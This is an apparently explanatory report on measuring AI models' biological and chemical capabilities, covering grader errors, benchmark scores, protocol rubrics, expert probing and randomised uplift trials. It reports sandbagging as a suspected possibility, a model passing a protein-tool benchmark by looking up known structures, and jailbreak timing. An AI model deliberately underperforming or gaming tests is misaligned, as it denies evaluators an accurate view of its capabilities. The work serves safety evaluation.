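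A grader that works well on one model's answers may do badly on the next model's, which may be longer or more persuasive. When AISI tests a new model, it typically has experts grade 50 of the model's answers from each question set as a check. AISI found no sign that its graders favoured their own answers, but McCaslin and colleagues cite other research in which graders recognised answers from their own family of models and scored them more generously. It is therefore worth checking each new grader for this bias.

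### Getting a fair score from experts

Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while novices with little time are closer to an ordinary user without AI. AISI tries to agree on the human baseline in advance with the people who will use the results, and to ask them whether they would be worried if a model beat it. Otherwise, an institute may spend months establishing a baseline and then be told it chose the wrong experts.

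Payment schemes are difficult to design well. AISI found that when people were paid a fee for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some responded to hard questions by typing a short wrong answer and moving on. Before large experiments, its staff now ask colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme. Long-standing relationships with experts also help.

The number of experts matters too. In AISI's May 2024 round, only two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each advanced chemistry question. With so few people, one careless or unusually good participant could noticeably change the average.

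### How much a small lead means

Grading errors and a limited number of questions can each make a model appear to beat experts when it has not. In this example, the expert score of 38% and the size of the test resemble those of AISI's biology set, and the other figures are invented.

Suppose a software grader accepts 95% of right answers but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a model truly gets 40% of the questions right, the grader will pass:

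- 95% of the 40% that are right, which is 38% of all answers;
- 10% of the 60% that are wrong, which is 6% of all answers.

The observed score is therefore 44%. To work back to the true score, evaluators subtract the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers and divide by the difference between its two acceptance rates:

(44% − 10%) ÷ (95% − 10%) = 40%

If the experts' true score is 38%, the model's real lead is 2 points. The lead would look like 6 points if evaluators compared the model's uncorrected 44% with an expert score that people had marked without error. The same software would give the experts about 42%, so evaluators can avoid most of this error by using one grader for both, provided that it is equally accurate on answers from people and models.

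Even the 2-point lead is not established. The test contains only 280 of the many questions that the writers could have asked, and another 280 might have suited the model better or worse. The usual 95% margin for a score of 40% is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 280) ≈ 0.057, or about 6 points

The model's score on all such questions could plausibly lie between 34% and 46%, and the experts' 38% is well inside that range. Correcting for the grader's errors widens the margin of error to nearly 7 points, and the experts' score also has a margin of error. Reducing the model's margin to 2 points would take about 2,300 questions. Asking the same 280 questions five times helps much less than it seems to, because it mostly averages out variation in the model's answers and adds no new questions.

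### AISI's biology and chemistry results

In the May 2024 round, AISI asked five models, identified only by colours, more than 600 private questions. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and automating laboratory work. Experts had web access and up to an hour for each question.

On average, most of the models did about as well as the experts. The "Green" model was slightly weaker, and the "Yellow" one gave more incomplete answers than the experts did. Performance varied widely between topics. The "Purple" model beat the experts at suggesting approaches to advanced biology problems, but models sometimes invented function names when they wrote code for laboratory robots. The models AISI tested were already available to the public and are now long out of date.

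The AI Security Institute's December 2025 Trends Report covers a longer period, using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The questions are about general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and interpreting results from scientific software.

| Question set | Expert score | First model to pass the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38% | First quarter of 2024 |
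| Chemistry | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 |

The experts' low scores reflect difficult questions. AISI's experts held doctorates or had equivalent professional experience, and AISI gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone with that background might know a great deal about biological threats and still struggle with a question about laboratory technique. AISI calls the comparison group PhD-level experts, which is fair for most purposes, but a group of working laboratory biologists would not necessarily score 38%.

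By 2025 the best models scored 0.6 above the experts in biology on AISI's relative scale. Their score was 60% higher than the experts', not 60 percentage points higher, which corresponds to about 61% of the questions. In 2022 models had scored 0.4 below the experts, or about 23%. The 2025 lead of about 23 percentage points is far too large to be explained by the grading errors or sampling margin in the worked example. Models also led in chemistry, but by a smaller margin.

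The American institute has begun to build similar tests with outside help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Government specialists helped decide its scope and how to classify the questions, according to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026). The questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone who means harm.

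Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically got around 50% of the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. The models answered most questions even when they recognised the possible harmful use. Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but these scores are for models tested alone, without novices using them.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

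The best-known test of practical biology knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with academic and non-profit partners. Its 322 questions are about problems that arise in virology laboratories, and many include images. The questions are meant to test knowledge that people usually gain through lab work rather than from textbooks.

SecureBio gave about three dozen expert virologists portions of the test that matched their specialties. They averaged 22.1% with internet access, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each was given, and newer models have done better than o3.

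| Who took the test | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | Questions in their own specialties, with internet access |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% | Model alone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | About 54% | Model alone, without the company's Codex software |
| Latest models in May 2026 | 55% to 61% | Models alone |
| Beam (November 2026) | 52% | Questions without images only |

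The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio, the score for Beam from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the May 2026 range from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Beam tied for third among 13 models, but on a reduced test that leaves out questions that require interpreting a picture. Beam's developers compare its score with an expert reference of 21.1%, one percentage point below the 22.1% in the original study.

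The human score also depends on whether experts work alone or in teams. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models match teams of top virologists, which means that teams score more than twice as high as the average individual expert. Laboratory scientists can usually ask a colleague, so the team score may be the better comparison for a well-organised group, while the individual score is more relevant to somebody working alone.

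### What low and high scores show

A low score can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model can't answer basic questions about a procedure, even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through that procedure. McCaslin and colleagues call this "ruling out" a capability and want evaluators to state in advance which scores would do so. In their example, a score below the science undergraduates' 60% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score would only mean that more testing is needed.

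A low score is much more reassuring on an easy test, with questions that any competent student could answer, than on a hard one. Practising virologists average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model that scored 20% might still give useful help with routine work.

A low score also has to reflect a real lack of ability. Refusals, poor prompts or a missing tool could all produce one, and so could "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised the possibility when OpenAI's new models did slightly worse than before on some biology tests, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A small drop is weak evidence of sandbagging, and Mowshowitz presented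 it as a worry rather than a finding, but the possibility is a good reason to investigate an unexpectedly low score before treating it as reassuring.

High scores are harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute cautions that knowledge alone is far from sufficient. Test writers supply a clear question with all the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with AI help scored 28%, far below what the latest models score alone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the transcripts of Active Site's laboratory trial that models often gave participants wrong advice.

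A high score shows only that the model might be able to help. That can justify precautions while slower studies are under way, but not a claim that an untrained person with the model has the abilities of a virologist.

### When question sets stop being useful

A question set is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. This often happens below 100%, because some of the questions or official answers are wrong. If 24 of the 300 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 92%, and a weaker model that happens to share some of the key's mistakes could match it. McCaslin and colleagues point to several public biology tests on which scores levelled off well below 100%, probably because of both saturation and errors of this kind.

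On the scores above, the best models still missed around 40% of the questions in AISI's biology set and the Virology Capabilities Test, so both tests can still show that one model knows more than another. But models passed the individual expert scores on both some time ago, and those scores were the natural place to draw a line between reassuring and worrying results. If every new leading model scores above that line, an institute can no longer use it to identify which models need closer attention.

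Saturation undermines the plan to begin with quick tests and move to slower ones only after a worrying result. Either every new model triggers the slower tests, which an institute may not have the staff to run, or the institute needs a higher threshold. It is hard to say where that threshold should be, because nobody has shown that a novice poses less risk with a model that scores 55% on the virology test than with one that scores 65%. Saturation would also make it harder to predict uplift from quick tests, because two models could have nearly identical scores and differ greatly in how well they help people.

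Writing harder questions can restore some of the lost information, and the harder biology sets still show differences between models. But writing such questions becomes more difficult as models improve. If most specialists get a question wrong, only a few people can check the official answer, and when a strong model gives a different answer, the evaluators may not know which is right.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking about experiments whose results are unpublished. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, for which seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. It can't have memorised the outcomes, and the answers come from the experiments rather than from a vote among experts. But with only 21 results, a score of 50% would have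 a margin of error of about 21 points if each prediction were marked simply right or wrong. Evaluators would need many more experiments to detect anything but a large difference between models.

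## Testing longer work: laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and expert probing

A model can answer hundreds of separate questions well and still be unable to plan a week of laboratory work. The steps of a long plan depend on one another, so errors build up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all ten steps of a plan right only about 60% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but separate questions don't test that skill either.

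Longer tests can also better reflect how messy real research is. OpenAI had 173 expert scientists write the tasks for LifeSciBench, its test of research skills. The tasks average four steps, and more than half require the model to interpret an attached file, such as a table or figure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a second test of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw data, and explains that images chosen for scientific papers may be clearer than the ambiguous ones scientists see at work. Neither test is about weapons, but anyone attempting a dangerous experiment would face the same ambiguity.

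### Writing a rubric

Evaluators grade long answers against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each part is worth. Adding up the points can give a useless answer a high score. For example, a model's plan for an experiment to find out which of two yeasts makes dough rise faster might score 19 out of 20 even if it leaves out measuring the dough.

The AI Security Institute deals with this problem by scoring laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so it can't work.

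Averages on such a scale can be misleading. If five attempts score 9 and five score 2, the average of 5.5 looks like a barely workable plan, although half of the attempts were good and half were useless. Evaluators should therefore report the share of attempts that pass as well as the average.

Rubrics can also be too lenient or too strict. A lenient rubric might give a point for mentioning a control experiment, even if the plan never explains what to compare. Models write fluently and mention a lot, so lenient marking makes them look more useful than they are. Strict rubrics make them look less useful than they are. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had when deciding which experiment to run next. Each of the 20 tasks has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Graders can apply these criteria consistently,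 but an agent may lose points for a sensible choice that the laboratory didn't make.

### Blind grading and agreement

Specialists grade more fairly when they don't know who wrote a plan. A grader who distrusts AI may search a model's plan for errors that they would overlook in a colleague's. In blind grading, the organisers remove the names and shuffle the models' plans together with plans by people. Models often write long, neatly formatted answers, so the organisers may also need to put every plan into the same layout. They can then ask the graders to guess which plans came from a model. If they do much better than chance, the grading was not really blind.

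At least two specialists should grade each plan separately before discussing it. Even when they rank the plans in the same order, they can disagree about which ones would work. Suppose the pass mark is five out of ten, and one grader gives three plans 3, 4 and 7 while another gives them 5, 6 and 9. The first grader fails two plans that the second passes. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. It is better to have a third specialist examine the disputed plans, and to report how many there were.

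AISI uses two AI models to grade its protocols. This is much faster than finding specialists, but both models may make the same mistake about laboratory work, in which case their agreement proves little. As with question sets, evaluators need to check these graders against human graders, and AISI says validating them is still a major part of its work.

### Trying a plan in the laboratory

Even careful graders can misjudge whether a plan would work. The most direct check is to carry out a harmless version of it. Whoever does this should follow the instructions exactly, because experienced scientists often correct small mistakes without thinking, and a plan that works for them might fail for a beginner. Robots are useful because they don't make such corrections. In three experiments for ABC-Bench, a liquid-handling robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high model, and the pieces of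 DNA joined as intended.

AISI has had selected protocols tested in a laboratory and reports that they were feasible. Testing high-scoring protocols shows whether the rubric passes ones that don't work, but evaluators would also have to test some low-scoring protocols to learn whether it rejects ones that work.

A laboratory can also return results to the model, which is closer to how people would use it. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard procedure for copying DNA more efficient. The model proposed changes, received the results and proposed further changes over several rounds. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that the experiment used a benign system in a tightly controlled setting. The experiment shows that a model can learn from results when other people run the laboratory well, but a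 novice working alone may not be able to run it that well.

### AISI's results on protocols and troubleshooting

The table gives AISI's main results up to December 2025, compared where possible with PhD-level experts.

| Task | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a protocol | Five or more out of ten on the rubric | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments from text | Experts scored 44% | Best models scored almost 90% higher than experts |
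| Troubleshooting from images and text | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | A model first beat the experts in mid-2025, on two of the tasks |
| Finding DNA sequences with database keys supplied | Share of attempts that succeed | 100% |
| Designing a whole plasmid | A complete, correct design | Models still struggled |

The protocol result matters because planning an experiment is hard without training. AISI says models can now produce in seconds a protocol that takes an expert several hours to write, though the speed may not matter much to an attacker with months to prepare. AISI also found that non-experts with AI were more likely to write a feasible protocol than those with only the internet.

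The troubleshooting figure, like those for AISI's question sets, is relative to the experts' score, so it does not mean that the models got 90% of the answers right. The experts scored 44%, and a score 90% higher than that is:

44% × 1.9 = 83.6%

The best models therefore scored a little under 84%. They led the experts by about 40 percentage points, a very large margin, but still lost about a sixth of the marks. Leads expressed as a percentage of the expert score also can't be compared between tasks where that score differs. On the image task where experts scored 64%, even a perfect model would score only 56% higher than they did.

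AISI's image tests are closer than its text questions to what a novice faces in the laboratory. They imitate how a beginner would ask for help, using pictures of things like bacterial colonies or equipment readings. Models' advice improved rapidly. Until shortly before mid-2025, it was far worse than what a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could give. But a beginner still has to take a useful picture and act on the answer.

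### Working through software tools

AISI's plasmid test shows that a model can master parts of a job without being able to finish it. A plasmid is a circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. To design one, the model has to identify the right sequences, retrieve them from a database, put them in order and produce a correctly formatted file.

Models find every sequence when AISI gives them the database keys. They have also improved at a harder version where they must work out which sequences they need. But they often fail to complete a design, for instance by joining the sequences in the wrong order. AISI suggests AI might cut this kind of work from weeks to days. The time saved would be most useful to someone who can recognise and correct a bad design, which a novice probably can't do.

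SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a similar pattern in ABC-Bench. The comparison group consisted of biologists with doctorates and at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two in coding. The leading models consistently matched or beat them on well-documented technical procedures, but were less consistent on tasks that required creativity.

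### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Some AI systems are built for one specialised biological task, such as designing proteins. Their developers may keep the code private to sell access or to prevent misuse. Keeping the code private offers weak protection if a general-purpose model can rebuild the tool from a published description.

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, a joint project of AISI and SecureBio, tested this with four coding agents, which are models that write and run software. The agents had to rebuild selected functions of three tools:

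- **CMD**, the researchers' label for a closed-source tool that designs molecules;
- **ProteinMPNN**, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape;
- **RFdiffusion3**, which generates new protein structures.

Each agent received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the full paper describing the tool or only its abstract. It had no internet access. The researchers measured the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. The table shows the average of three attempts with the full paper.

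| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6%* | 0% | 18.2% |

*GPT-5.6 Sol looked up known structures instead of building a working tool.

The agents could score above 100% without building a better tool than the original, because they knew which measure counted and could concentrate on it, while the original developers had wider aims. For CMD, the measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may still have no use. All four agents reached the top of this scale, so the test can't distinguish between them.

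The RFdiffusion3 results show why evaluators need to inspect an agent's work as well as its score. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original tool, but 86% to 98% of its structures were nearly identical to ones in a public database. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60% on its best attempt, but almost all of its structures lacked a common structural feature found in nearly all of the original tool's structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore concluded that no agent had clearly rebuilt this tool.

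The agents may have failed because 12 hours was too short, so these failures do not show that they lack the ability. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's own training code under the same limit, it scored 0%. ProteinMPNN's own code reached 89%, roughly matching the agents that scored about 90%.

Some agents may also have remembered code from their training. A second model checked the transcripts of all 72 attempts and flagged 24 for possible recall, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN. This tool is older and widely copied, so success with it may overstate how well an agent would do with an unfamiliar one. CMD is a better test in this respect because its code has never been public, but its measure was the least demanding.

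The full paper helped the agents less than one might expect. For ProteinMPNN, average performance rose from 84.5% with the abstract alone to 92.2% with the paper. The average attempt cost about $13 to $31, depending on the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control over a tool's capabilities, and they suggest exploring controls on data. This is a reasonable inference, and their design supports the point about data, because they gave the agents the training data, which an attacker might find harder to get than a description of the method.

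They also suggest that coding agents lower the expertise needed to rebuild such tools. But the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a novice could set up the agent, find the data or recognise a lookup table that only appears to work. SecureBio has nevertheless begun to use this kind of task, and its pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol included rebuilding published biological tools.

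### A simulated laboratory

Outside contractors also test models for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its new models in November, describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in a simulation.

According to the passages Turner quotes, Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design two levels of checks on its initial findings. In a real laboratory, the project would take several weeks. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility.

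Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur found large improvements, whereas OpenAI's own biology tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes rather than a clear jump. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging, which might explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the model became better at managing long projects without learning much more biology. That improvement would raise its score on Sequitur's test but might not show up in a set of short tasks.

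OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on this test, which makes even a large improvement hard to act on. To set one, the evaluators would need to know how trained scientists perform in the same simulation, and whether performance there predicts performance in a real laboratory.

A simulation can make a model look more capable than it is, because it contains only the problems its designers thought to include and may report them more clearly than a real laboratory would. In real laboratories, samples get contaminated, equipment drifts out of adjustment and people mislabel tubes. Assuming a good facility has a similar effect, since many attackers would not have one. But a simulation can also understate ability, because the software may be unable to represent an unusual method that would work in reality and may treat it as a failure.

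### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation can fall short in more ways on longer tasks. An agent may fail because its software doesn't handle a tool properly or because it runs out of time, even if the model has the necessary scientific knowledge.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried different scaffolds on ProteinMPNN. Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with a simple scaffold and 0% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, probably because of problems with tool use. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 percentage points when the models used their own companies' software. Each condition had only one attempt, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an evaluator who had used only Claude Code would have badly underestimated Kimi K3.

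Missing guidance can have a similar effect. In LabBench, the two best agents met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. By giving one-sentence hints, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents had the relevant knowledge. Whether evaluators should give such hints depends on the threat model. A trained biologist could supply one, but a novice wouldn't know what to say, so it would be useful to report scores with and without hints. The scores are also low partly because the test's designers reworked any task that a model passed too easily.

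### Probing by specialists

In expert red-teaming, a specialist can respond to what the model has just written. A useful session needs a plan, but one loose enough that the session doesn't become another fixed test. The organisers choose a scenario, a model version and a time limit, and decide whether the specialist should use everything they know or imitate a beginner. Because a session might produce dangerous information, the organisers also need secure computers and rules about who may read the results.

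The organisers should save every message and ask the specialists to note which parts of the model's answers were wrong, new or easy to find elsewhere. It helps if specialists write down their own ideas beforehand, because later they may not remember which ideas came from the model. Other specialists can then score the transcripts against a rubric without knowing which model produced them.

Expert probing can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to write a question about. A specialist can follow up an odd answer, or challenge a correct one to see whether the model abandons it. In a trial of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and asked them to look for sensitive ideas about existing and new biological threats. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

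That verdict is reassuring only about people without specialist knowledge, whose early efforts the experts imitated with short, open-ended prompts. An expert who brought a partial idea and worked on it with the model for days might get much further. Two experts are also too few to show how much the result depended on their approach.

Time is one of the few things evaluators can measure in this work. AISI has recorded how long its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The expert could use a publicly known method in the first test but had to develop a new one in the second, so the increase may overstate how much stronger the later safeguards were. If someone publishes the new method, the next attacker may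 need only minutes.

Comparing models is difficult because specialists learn from testing the first model and may get better answers from the second simply by asking better questions. Organisers can reduce this problem by giving several specialists both models, unnamed and in random order. The model may also change during an assessment. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some external filters switched off, it rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, so the first finding applied only to the early version.

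## Designing and running a randomised uplift trial

Active Site ran the best-documented randomised uplift trial in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory working on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Los Alamos ran a pilot with ten of its own employees, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

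Researchers seldom report what went wrong when they publish a trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the latest version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list nine problems described by the 16 practitioners and nine possible remedies. The remedies are early suggestions that still need testing. RAND's March 2026 version, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, is a working paper that may not have gone through formal peer review. The interviewers approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company. Hong also co-authored the interview study, so it and the Active Site trial are not fully independent sources.

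### Approval and safety

The researchers first submit their plan to an ethics committee (an institutional review board in the United States), which checks that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to and can leave without penalty. The law may not require this approval for privately funded studies, but Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend getting it because it makes the work more legitimate.

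Ethics committees mainly protect participants, but a trial of dangerous capabilities could also harm outsiders if people learned risky skills from it or if the published material was useful to an attacker. Active Site also consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publication and authorised it.

The task has to be safe even when people do it badly, because beginners will make mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a task should use no hazardous materials and that no likely mistake should create any. Active Site chose harmless materials. It also made sure that the tasks did not combine into one working process, so the trial could not show whether anyone could connect the steps.

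Readers should also check who had a say in the design. Two of Active Site's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, each had a representative on the advisory board. Staff from the three companies whose models the participants used helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over design or implementation. Consulting the companies makes sense because they know their models well, but readers can only take their involvement into account if the report discloses it.

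### Piloting the tasks

A pilot shows whether people understand the instructions and whether the task is about the right difficulty. If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, or nearly everyone fails even with it, the trial will show little or no difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. Their own task was too easy, although staff had helped participants who got stuck. They suggest making a task harder by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. Time limits seem reasonable, but mislabelling samples could make the trial test something outside the threat model.

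Active Site had the opposite problem. Its researchers expected from pilot work that 18.8% of the control arm would complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% did. One task was much easier than expected, and the other two were much harder. Small pilots can easily mislead in this way. If 4 of 20 pilot participants succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give people more time to finish.

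One practitioner proposed having AI agents try the tasks first. That would be a cheap way to find loopholes and unclear instructions, though it can't show how well a beginner will handle the equipment.

### Recruitment and AI training

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit people who resemble attackers in relevant ways. They usually choose students because students are available and cost less than professionals. One practitioner studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

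Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Half of its participants came from biological fields, so its "novices" were new to lab work but may have known a fair amount of theory. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for most of their weapon types. A narrower group varies less, which makes an effect easier to detect, but the result applies to fewer people.

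Researchers also have to decide how skilled participants should be at using AI. Untrained participants represent casual users fairly well, but a determined attacker would practise. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

Active Site gave everyone four hours of general AI training before assigning them to an arm. Training only the AI arm would have mixed the effect of the training with that of the model. But people in the control arm then couldn't use the tool they had learned about, which may have discouraged them.

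Training does not guarantee that participants can use a model well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who completed a short role-playing exercise rated their own understanding of AI at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, but self-ratings don't show whether someone can get a useful answer from a model. A practical test is a better measure of that skill. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of developers who repair security flaws with AI, excludes anyone who fails both practice tasks. Trials that use such a filter should apply it before randomisation, so that access to AI can't affect who passes.

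### Randomisation

The simplest way to assign people to arms is at random, like tossing a coin for each person. In a small trial, this could put most of the skilled people in one arm by chance. Researchers can reduce that risk through stratification, which means measuring skill first, sorting people into groups by skill, and randomising within each group. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of people teaching themselves about AI, researchers first tested participants and classed anyone with eight or more correct answers as advanced.

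Active Site stratified the randomisation only by whether people attended in the morning or the afternoon, to ensure enough laboratory space. The two arms were still similar at the start. An independent statistician ran the draw using public random numbers published at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could rerun it to get a result they preferred.

In most trials, each person works either with the model or without it throughout. In a crossover trial, each person does both. This requires fewer people, but what they learn in the first round carries over into the second. Gupta and colleagues combined the two designs. Some people planned without the model and then revised with it, one group planned only without it, and another planned only with it. Everybody who worked without the model on the first day could serve as a control for the group that had it from the start.

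### Rules for the control arm

A trial's result is relative to what the control arm could use. Active Site's control arm had the internet, and its AI arm had both the internet and the models. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* restricted its AI group to AI tools, which tests whether AI is a good replacement for other sources. Active Site's design fits misuse better, since an attacker with a chatbot can still use search engines.

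Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so ordinary internet access includes some AI. Active Site blocked these summaries and AI websites on the devices and the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging.

Participants can also break the rules, and those in the control arm can get the treatment far more easily in an AI trial than in a drug trial. When they use it, uplift usually looks smaller. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, but a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI. The control arm's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured difference falls from 20 points to 15. The trial then needs 118 people per arm to detect the difference, up from 59.

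The practitioners suggested monitoring participants' devices, keeping the trial arms apart and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants could admit to cheating without losing money. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since some participants may not have admitted it.

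Help can also spread between participants. Los Alamos kept people apart because it was studying the threat from a lone attacker. A trial of the threat from organised groups would have to let people work together, and should assign whole teams to one arm or the other. This needs more participants, because members of a team tend to succeed or fail together.

### Keeping the model the same

Companies often update their models, sometimes without announcing it. A practitioner on a cybersecurity trial noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. A change like that during a three-month trial could mean that early and late participants use quite different tools.

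The best remedy is for the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the whole trial. But that version may be out of date by the time the results appear, and a real attacker would switch to something better. Active Site let its participants use new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Everyone in the AI arm got each model at the same time, so the comparison between the arms was fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than to any one.

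### Pay and expectations

A volunteer on a fixed fee may be less motivated than a real attacker. A bonus for success narrows that gap but gives the control arm a reason to cheat. *Helpful or Harmful?* pays a fixed amount whatever the result, while Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that pay should not be so high that people feel unable to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to use bonuses only where researchers can control and monitor the devices participants use.

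Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect the result. People with AI might try harder because they expect to succeed, or check less because they trust the model. The trial should count some of these effects, because real attackers would also know they were using AI. Any disappointment in the control arm is a source of bias, though, because an attacker who had never had the model would not feel deprived of it. Researchers can at least ask both arms about effort and frustration, as Active Site did.

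### Assessment and outcomes

The people who judge the results should not know which participants had access to AI. At Active Site, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who played no part in the assessment collected the samples. Staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Most of the tests were physical measurements, which depend less on opinion than a specialist's mark for a written plan does.

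Researchers name one primary outcome in advance, because a trial that measures twenty outcomes will probably show a difference in one of them by chance. Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks. This outcome is closer to the real concern than success at any one task, but so few participants achieved it that the researchers had little to compare.

Milestones can recover some of the lost information. Active Site defined an easier intermediate goal for each task and later compared how far people had got through the steps. Los Alamos recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This yields more data from each person, though it can't show who would have reached the end unaided.

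Active Site also tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each outcome reflected a different skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of giving at least one false positive, so readers should treat a single positive result among them as a lead to follow up.

### The analysis plan and dropouts

Before the trial starts, researchers register its primary outcome and main analysis with a public service that records the date. Otherwise, they could choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. Active Site registered the trial before participants began. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm.

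Plans still change for good reasons. Because so few people succeeded, the team replaced its planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. After the trial ended, it also cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original, to match what its own staff could achieve with the supplies provided. The researchers did not yet know how this would affect the comparison, which makes the change much less worrying. Reporting the results under both pass marks would still be best.

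The plan should set out how dropouts will be analysed. The safest approach is to analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to and count dropouts as failures. Suppose that AI makes no difference, each arm has 100 people, and 20 in each succeed. If 30 struggling people leave the AI arm but only 10 leave the control arm, analysing only those who stayed would give a success rate of 29% with AI and 22% without.

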